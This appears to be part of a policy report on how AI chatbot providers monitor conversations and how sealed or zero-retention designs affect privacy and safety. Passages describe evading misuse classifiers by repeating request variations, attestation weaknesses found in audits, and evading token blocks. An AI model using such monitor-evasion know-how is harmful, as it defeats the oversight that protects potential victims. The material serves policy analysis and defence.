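Telling users when a request has been refused or given a weaker answer has a similar advantage. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to disclose when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. Users who trust this promise no longer need to suspect interference behind every poor reply. The notice should also state whether the refusal or downgrade counts against the user's account, because users may otherwise assume that it does.

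### Appeals, warnings and old flags

Appeals can reduce the expected cost of a mistake. In the earlier example, a mistake would cost the woman $10,000, so she asks about her father's tablets only if the chance of one is below 1 in 500. Suppose that the whole cost came from losing her account, and that appeals restored 90% of wrongly closed accounts after an interruption that cost her $200. Her expected loss from a mistake would fall to $1,180, and she would ask if the chance of one was below about 1 in 59. If appeals restored only 10% of such accounts, the threshold would change only slightly, to about 1 in 451.

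No company has published the figure she needs, which is how often appeals succeed for people who hadn't broken the rules.

According to OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), the company "may" notify users of its reasons when it acts against them, and reverses its decision if an appeal succeeds. It also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to further action. The warning is presumably aimed at people who flood the system, but it could discourage a nervous user who isn't sure her complaint is strong enough.

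*Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, illustrates what users object to. In it, a cybersecurity recruiter describes losing an account for "Cyber Abuse" after pasting in the résumés of candidates for jobs that involve simulated attacks. The recruiter says OpenAI rejected the appeal with a stock message that ruled out further appeals. This is one person's unverified account, and the recruiter only infers from the standard wording that nobody read the appeal. OpenAI could have addressed that suspicion by identifying the conversation that led to the ban, whether or not the ban was right.

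Giving specific reasons for a warning also limits how much lawful use it discourages. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* describes a warning as a chance to adjust, not an immediate suspension. But a user who learns only that she broke a rule on harmful content has to guess which chat prompted the warning, and may avoid several lawful subjects to be safe. If the company quotes the message it objected to, she can avoid repeating it and keep discussing the other subjects.

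Retention limits would reduce the harm from mistaken flags. When a reviewer dismisses a flag, the company could delete the classifier score and return the chat to its ordinary retention period. After a ban, it should keep the text until the time for appeals has passed, because the text may be the user's best evidence. No company should keep a score longer than the text it was based on, though Anthropic's rules now allow this. Ending the practice would do little harm to safety if the company kept a proper record of confirmed threats. Deleting everything quickly would be riskier, because OpenAI needed old records to re-examine past bans after Tumbler Ridge.

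### A warning in the chat window

Google warns Gemini users about human reviewers where they decide what to type, which is more honest than putting the warning in a privacy policy. But telling someone with a question about a miscarriage to leave out anything a reviewer shouldn't see comes close to telling them not to ask.

The warning also applies equally to every subject and omits how often reviewers read chats and what they do next. Christakis argues that labels cannot solve the problem while the product keeps encouraging people to confide in it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, has noted that such warnings risk shifting responsibility onto users.

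A better notice would explain that software checks chats for signs of serious harm, that staff read some of those it flags, and that people may ask about illness, drugs or violence in fiction. It would link to the referral rules and the latest figures. Users could see it when they open an account and whenever the rules change, rather than above every question. The most private subjects may need a separate kind of chat that staff cannot easily open, because a notice does not stop staff from reading chats.

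### The figures in a useful report

Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and reversals, along with reports of child abuse material and data on government requests. Its half-yearly summary does not cover flags, human reviews or its own referrals to the police, which are the figures that matter most to a worried user.

| Figure | Detail it needs | What readers could work out |
|---|---|---|
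| Flags | Subject, and the share that reviewers dismiss | Which lawful topics attract false positives |
| Human reviews | Number of users and chats | The chance that a person reads a chat |
| Bans | Reason for each | How many concern what users asked, as opposed to fake accounts or location |
| Reversals | Reason and waiting time | Whether an appeal is worth making |
| Referrals | Country and type of threat | How rare they are, and whether they are increasing |
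| Outcomes | No action, visit, arrest, charge or conviction | How often a report concerned a real danger |

Each count also needs a denominator. If a company had 500 million users, and in one year its human reviewers read the chats of 100,000 of them and it referred 800 to the police, the average user's chance would be 1 in 5,000 of having her chats read and 1 in 625,000 of being referred. From these invented figures, a user could see that she had little reason to fear the police and somewhat more reason to fear a stranger reading her chats.

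Changes in method can make a trend misleading. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and described using hash-matching to find known material. In the second half, it reported 5,005 and listed classifiers as well. The increase may reflect more abuse, better detection, or both. A rise in police referrals would be just as ambiguous without a note on what had changed.

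The number of overturned bans leaves out mistakes that nobody appeals, so a company could also have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans. If they found 30 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the estimated error rate would be 3%, plus or minus about one percentage point. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, so this hypothetical rate would mean about 340,000 mistakes, roughly eight times the number of bans it overturned. Reviewers could sample bans for violence or drugs separately so that fake accounts don't dominate the result.

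Very small counts of police referrals could expose an investigation or identify someone, for example if a country had only one. Companies can deal with this by delaying publication and giving ranges. Anthropic already does both for American national security demands, which it reports annually after a one-year delay. For 2024 it reported between 0 and 99 demands, affecting between 0 and 99 accounts. Such wide ranges would hide most changes in police referrals, so bands of ten would be more useful.

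Regulators can require reports, but their rules may cover only part of a service. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company detects and acts on violations, but the Act applies only to certain features of Claude.ai. A rule meant to address chilling effects would have to cover private chats and the company's own referrals.

The outcomes of referrals will be the hardest figures to collect, because the police may not tell a company what they found. Rijo noted that OpenAI gave no outcomes with its referral total. The company's promised safety reports could add them, or a regulator could ask the police for the results and publish them in aggregate. If three-quarters of referrals turned out to involve no danger, defenders of monitoring could still argue that the rest were worth it, but they would have to weigh them against a known number of mistaken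 police visits.

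## Technical limits on who can read conversations

AI companies mostly protect privacy by promising not to read conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* contains one of the more careful promises, which applies to business customers who use its most capable models. When approved reviewers open a flagged chat, the access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. But Anthropic still holds the text, so it can change the rule, a court can demand the chat, and a thief can steal it.

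Christakis calls this promise-based privacy and contrasts it with constraint-based privacy, in which technical and organisational limits restrict what insiders can do. Confidential computing is a strong form of constraint because the model runs inside hardware designed to prevent even the company's own staff from reading the conversation.

### How a sealed question travels

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, handles AI tasks that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Meta's Private Processing does similar work for WhatsApp. In May 2026 Meta began using it for a chatbot mode called Incognito Chat. *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (Meta, 2026) presents the mode as a place for questions about health, loans or careers.

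Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, describe how a request reaches Apple's system:

1. The phone shows an Apple server that it may use the service and receives a long-lived token. Apple signs the token "blind", without seeing what it signs, so it cannot later connect the token with the phone's owner.
2. The phone exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens, each meant to admit one request. Apple limits how many it issues.
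3. The phone checks which software the answering server is running.
4. The phone encrypts the question for that server and sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the phone's network address but cannot read the question. The server can read the question but does not see the address.
5. The server decrypts the question, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request.

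The software check is called remote attestation. The server's hardware signs a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The phone then looks for the same fingerprint in a public log to which the company can add entries but from which it cannot remove them. If m is the fingerprint and L the log, the phone sends its question only if

the signature on m is valid, and m is in L.

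Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program behaves well, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out. A program that copied every chat would pass if the company had entered it in the log. Because of the log, however, the company cannot run such a program without leaving evidence that researchers could find. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) makes it a design requirement that tampering either stop the system or become publicly discoverable.

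Deletion also depends on the server's software. The server has to read a question to answer it, and encryption cannot make it delete the question afterward. Users therefore need someone to inspect the software and confirm that it keeps no log.

### What reviewers found

Meta commissioned two security firms to examine Private Processing. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded configuration files after taking the software's fingerprint. A malicious insider could have used such a file to add code that copied every message, and phones would still have accepted the server as genuine. In another, an attacker who broke into a server once could have reused its attestation indefinitely to impersonate it. Meta fixed both problems. Before launch, it fully fixed 16 issues,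 partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

NCC Group, the other firm, found 21 issues, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* summarises NCC Group's verdict as a strong privacy design with critical dependencies. Some of these dependencies are on other companies. Cloudflare maintains the public log and Fastly runs the relay, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025).

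Both reviews came before Incognito Chat. In the month it launched, the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public log and found 30 still in their initial state and 10 never set up. This suggests that outsiders could not use the log as intended, which left users relying more on Meta's assurances. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) notes that the finding does not show Meta could read the chats.

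Apple publishes the programs its servers run but only part of the source code, and outsiders cannot rebuild the programs to check that they match the source. Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it broadly follows the published design. They also found that a "one-time" token could be used two to five times, and that Apple's servers did not check the signature on the long-lived token. These flaws affect who can use the service but do not let Apple's staff read questions. A separate flaw could allow someone to link requests from the same device, but only the server that processes a request receives everything needed to do so.

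In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. Users must now also trust components from Google, Intel and NVIDIA, although Apple still approves the software.

The reviews give fairly good reason to believe that an ordinary employee cannot browse these chats. They give less assurance about a determined insider or an attacker with physical access to the machines, since Trail of Bits warns that the hardware Meta uses does not fully withstand advanced physical attacks. Even imperfect protection helps people who fear routine human review a lot.

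### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes that chatbot companies offer a clearly labelled "Sealed Mode" for people who use a chatbot in place of a doctor, therapist or other confidant. He would start with health and wellbeing, and thinks the same argument applies to legal problems and personal crises. The company could not use these chats for training or advertising, or sample them at random to check quality. It would delete them quickly, apart from a short period of security logging.

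The company could still run narrow automated checks, such as one for an imminent threat of self-harm, and pass a chat to a human reviewer in exceptional cases. It would have to define those cases beforehand and record each one for auditors. With the user's permission, the company could also keep a separate health profile listing conditions, medicines and allergies. Incognito Chat, by contrast, loses its context when the user closes the app or locks the phone, so someone with a chronic illness would have to explain it again each time.

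Christakis would restrict Sealed Mode to its subject and have it refuse or redirect everything else, so that people couldn't use it as a general way to hide abuse. Users would lose some convenience, and the company might face higher costs, slower answers or missing features. He leaves open whether companies, standards bodies or regulators should vouch for the system, but insists that an independent party be able to verify it.

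The proposal would help a woman with a question about miscarriage more than a novelist researching a poisoning, whose question might fall outside the permitted subject. It would also leave some of its intended users afraid. Someone describing suicidal thoughts, an obvious candidate for Sealed Mode, is among the most likely to trigger its exception for human review. Christakis does not promise absolute secrecy, so the label would have to state that exception clearly.

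### What safety monitoring survives

A misuse classifier can run inside a sealed system and block an answer immediately. *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (Chan, 2026) quotes WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, as saying that Incognito Chat steers users towards helpful information, then refuses, and eventually stops responding. This does not require anyone at Meta to read the chat.

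Misuse spread over many chats is harder to stop. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will succeed. If a classifier stops 99% of attempts and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 variations gets through is

1 − 0.99^200 = 87%.

If someone tries to misuse an AI assistant two hundred times, a company that can see the attempts together will notice the pattern long before the last one. A sealed system that keeps no record of earlier chats can't detect that pattern because it has nothing to compare each new attempt with.

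Apple's tokens partly address this problem. Limiting how many tokens each device receives slows such an attack, and blocking a long-lived token could shut out an abusive device without revealing its owner. Apple included the long-lived token in each request so that it could act on abuse later, but says it does not currently do so. If Apple began blocking these tokens, the missing signature check would let attackers evade a block by altering the token.

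Reviewing a case, warning a victim or calling the police requires some information to leave the system. A company has four main options:

| Option | What staff can see | Misuse it misses | Fear that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block only | Nothing | Patterns across chats, and threats that need a police response | Doubt about the seal, and unease about automated scanning |
| Release chats above a set threshold | The few chats that score highest | Threats below the threshold, and patterns across chats | A small chance of a human reader or police report |
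| Keep only counts | Totals by type of misuse | Individual threats, although the company can see trends | Nearly the same as under blocking only |
| Delete unflagged chats quickly | Flagged chats, and others until deletion | Patterns that develop after deletion | Being flagged and read, much as now |

Safeguards that only block, without reporting to anyone, give lawful users the most reassurance, but they end proactive referral for the chats they cover. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in three months. If a sealed mode with such safeguards attracted a tenth of ordinary users but half of those who write credible threats, about 100 of those referrals would be lost. Some people might confide a violent thought only in such a mode, where the assistant could still urge them to get help, but nobody outside the chat would know if that failed.

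Technical limits on access would also make the assistant's own mistakes harder to investigate. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise an AI system when even the company cannot see what users asked. If such a system encouraged someone to harm himself, his family might have no record to take to court. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, by contrast, draw on chats that OpenAI kept.

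Releasing chats above a threshold still allows the company to refer the clearest threats. In the earlier example with two classifiers, reviewers read the chats of 24,000 lawful users out of 1.2 billion, or 1 in 50,000. Sealing the system would stop staff from opening anyone else's chats, but it would not reduce that number. It would also prevent the company from quietly lowering the threshold, because doing so would change the software's fingerprint. This works only if the fingerprint covers the threshold. Storing the threshold in a separate configuration file could repeat the weakness that Trail of Bits found at Meta.

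The option has two further drawbacks. Publishing the software for inspection could give attackers a copy of the classifier to test their messages on. And because Apple's and Meta's systems hide who is asking, the police might receive a released threat without the user's name. The phone could include the user's identity in the encrypted request, to be revealed only if the chat is released, but users would then give up some anonymity to make referral possible.

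Counts reveal little about any one user if the groups are large, and tools such as Clio already produce summaries of this kind. A company could use them to notice a new form of attack and then train its classifier to block it. They would not help a person whom a single user is threatening.

Quick deletion needs no special hardware, but it does little for someone who fears a classifier will misread her chat, because flagged chats are exempt. Of the four options, releasing chats above a threshold seems the best compromise for general use. Blocking alone suits subjects such as miscarriage, where a company is unlikely to miss much misuse.

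### Zero retention for business customers

Many businesses already have stronger protection than consumers. When a business connects a model to its own software, OpenAI normally keeps logs for up to 30 days, but under zero data retention it doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing a request. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under a zero-retention agreement.

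Anthropic made a much larger exception in June 2026, when it required business customers using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, to let it keep their chats for 30 days. Anthropic expected the decision to be unpopular but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

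OpenAI agreed about the danger but proposed a different solution. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing on 19 August. The system automatically looks for patterns across chats, such as a user asking about weaknesses in a company's software in one chat and about remote access or security tools in another. The chats stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted so that only the customer's keys can unlock them. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem, while the customer receives the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal.

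Anthropic soon announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can store the chats in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans them, and flags go to the customer's staff. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still described the rollout as a future step. In the meantime, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero retention, which it may withdraw.

These designs let a company look for patterns across chats without its own staff reading them. But someone still has to store the chats, so the designs do little to protect employees who fear their employer. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for some models while it investigates or prevents a severe risk. After written notice, its staff could read that customer's flagged chats.

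OpenAI does not offer the new system to people on its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, and the business design would be hard to adapt for them. When the system flags a bank employee, the bank can investigate. If individual users held their own chats and received their own flags, a would-be attacker would learn from a flag that he was under suspicion. A consumer version would need a trusted outsider to hold the chats and receive the flags, as the bank does.

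### Models on the user's own device

A model that runs entirely on a person's own computer sends nothing to a provider, so no company can scan, store or report the conversation. Someone with the right equipment can take a question to such a model instead, and this substitution may remove the fear of company monitoring altogether. The chat may still leave a record on the device, which a partner could open or the police could seize.

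Local models are usually less capable, because a phone or laptop has far less computing power than a data centre. Someone who asks a weaker model about a frightening symptom may get a worse answer. Setting up a local model also takes some skill, so the people with the most to fear from monitoring may not be the ones who benefit.

Dangerous users can also switch to local models. A local model may refuse a harmful request, but no company will notice repeated attempts or warn a victim. This weakens the case for intensive monitoring of consumer assistants where a local model would help an attacker just as much. The case remains stronger for subjects such as pathogens if only the most capable models give substantial help.

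Built-in AI features do not always show users where their questions are processed. On the Mac software that Dittmar and colleagues tested, proofreading ran on the device, while making a list or summarising selected text used Apple's cloud. The software selected between the two automatically, without notifying the user, and had no setting for local processing only. A person who wants to be certain that their questions stay on the device therefore has to choose a model that works without a connection.

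### Whether users would believe it

Few people will check a software fingerprint, so most will judge a sealed service by the company's reputation. Meta introduced Incognito Chat days after it removed end-to-end encrypted chats from Instagram, which Malwarebytes' *Meta's confusing new approach to chat privacy* (2026) called confusing. Users who remember the removal may reasonably wonder how long the new protection will last.

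Some people clearly want stronger protection. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey in which 45% of American adults said chatbot companies should never store health information. However, this is an opinion about what companies should do, and it does not show that those people would ask more questions in chats the company could not read. The failure of the encryption assurance in Kazakhstan is also discouraging.

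Even so, a user does not need complete faith in the seal. The woman with the question about her father's tablets will ask if she thinks the chance of being misread and punished is below 1 in 500. Suppose she puts that chance at 1 in 200 in an ordinary chat and at zero in a chat that is truly sealed and only blocks. If x is her confidence in the seal, she will ask when

(1 − x) / 200 < 1 / 500,

which means when she is more than 60% sure that it works. Someone who holds back because she dislikes being watched, as Penney's theory suggests, may need more reassurance, since software still scans what she types.

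A sealed mode could also make people more cautious in their other chats. Its label reminds users that the company can read those chats, and some may stop asking sensitive questions there without ever trying the sealed mode. To find out whether those questions had moved to the sealed mode, the company would have to collect at least a count of sensitive topics from it and tell users it was doing so.
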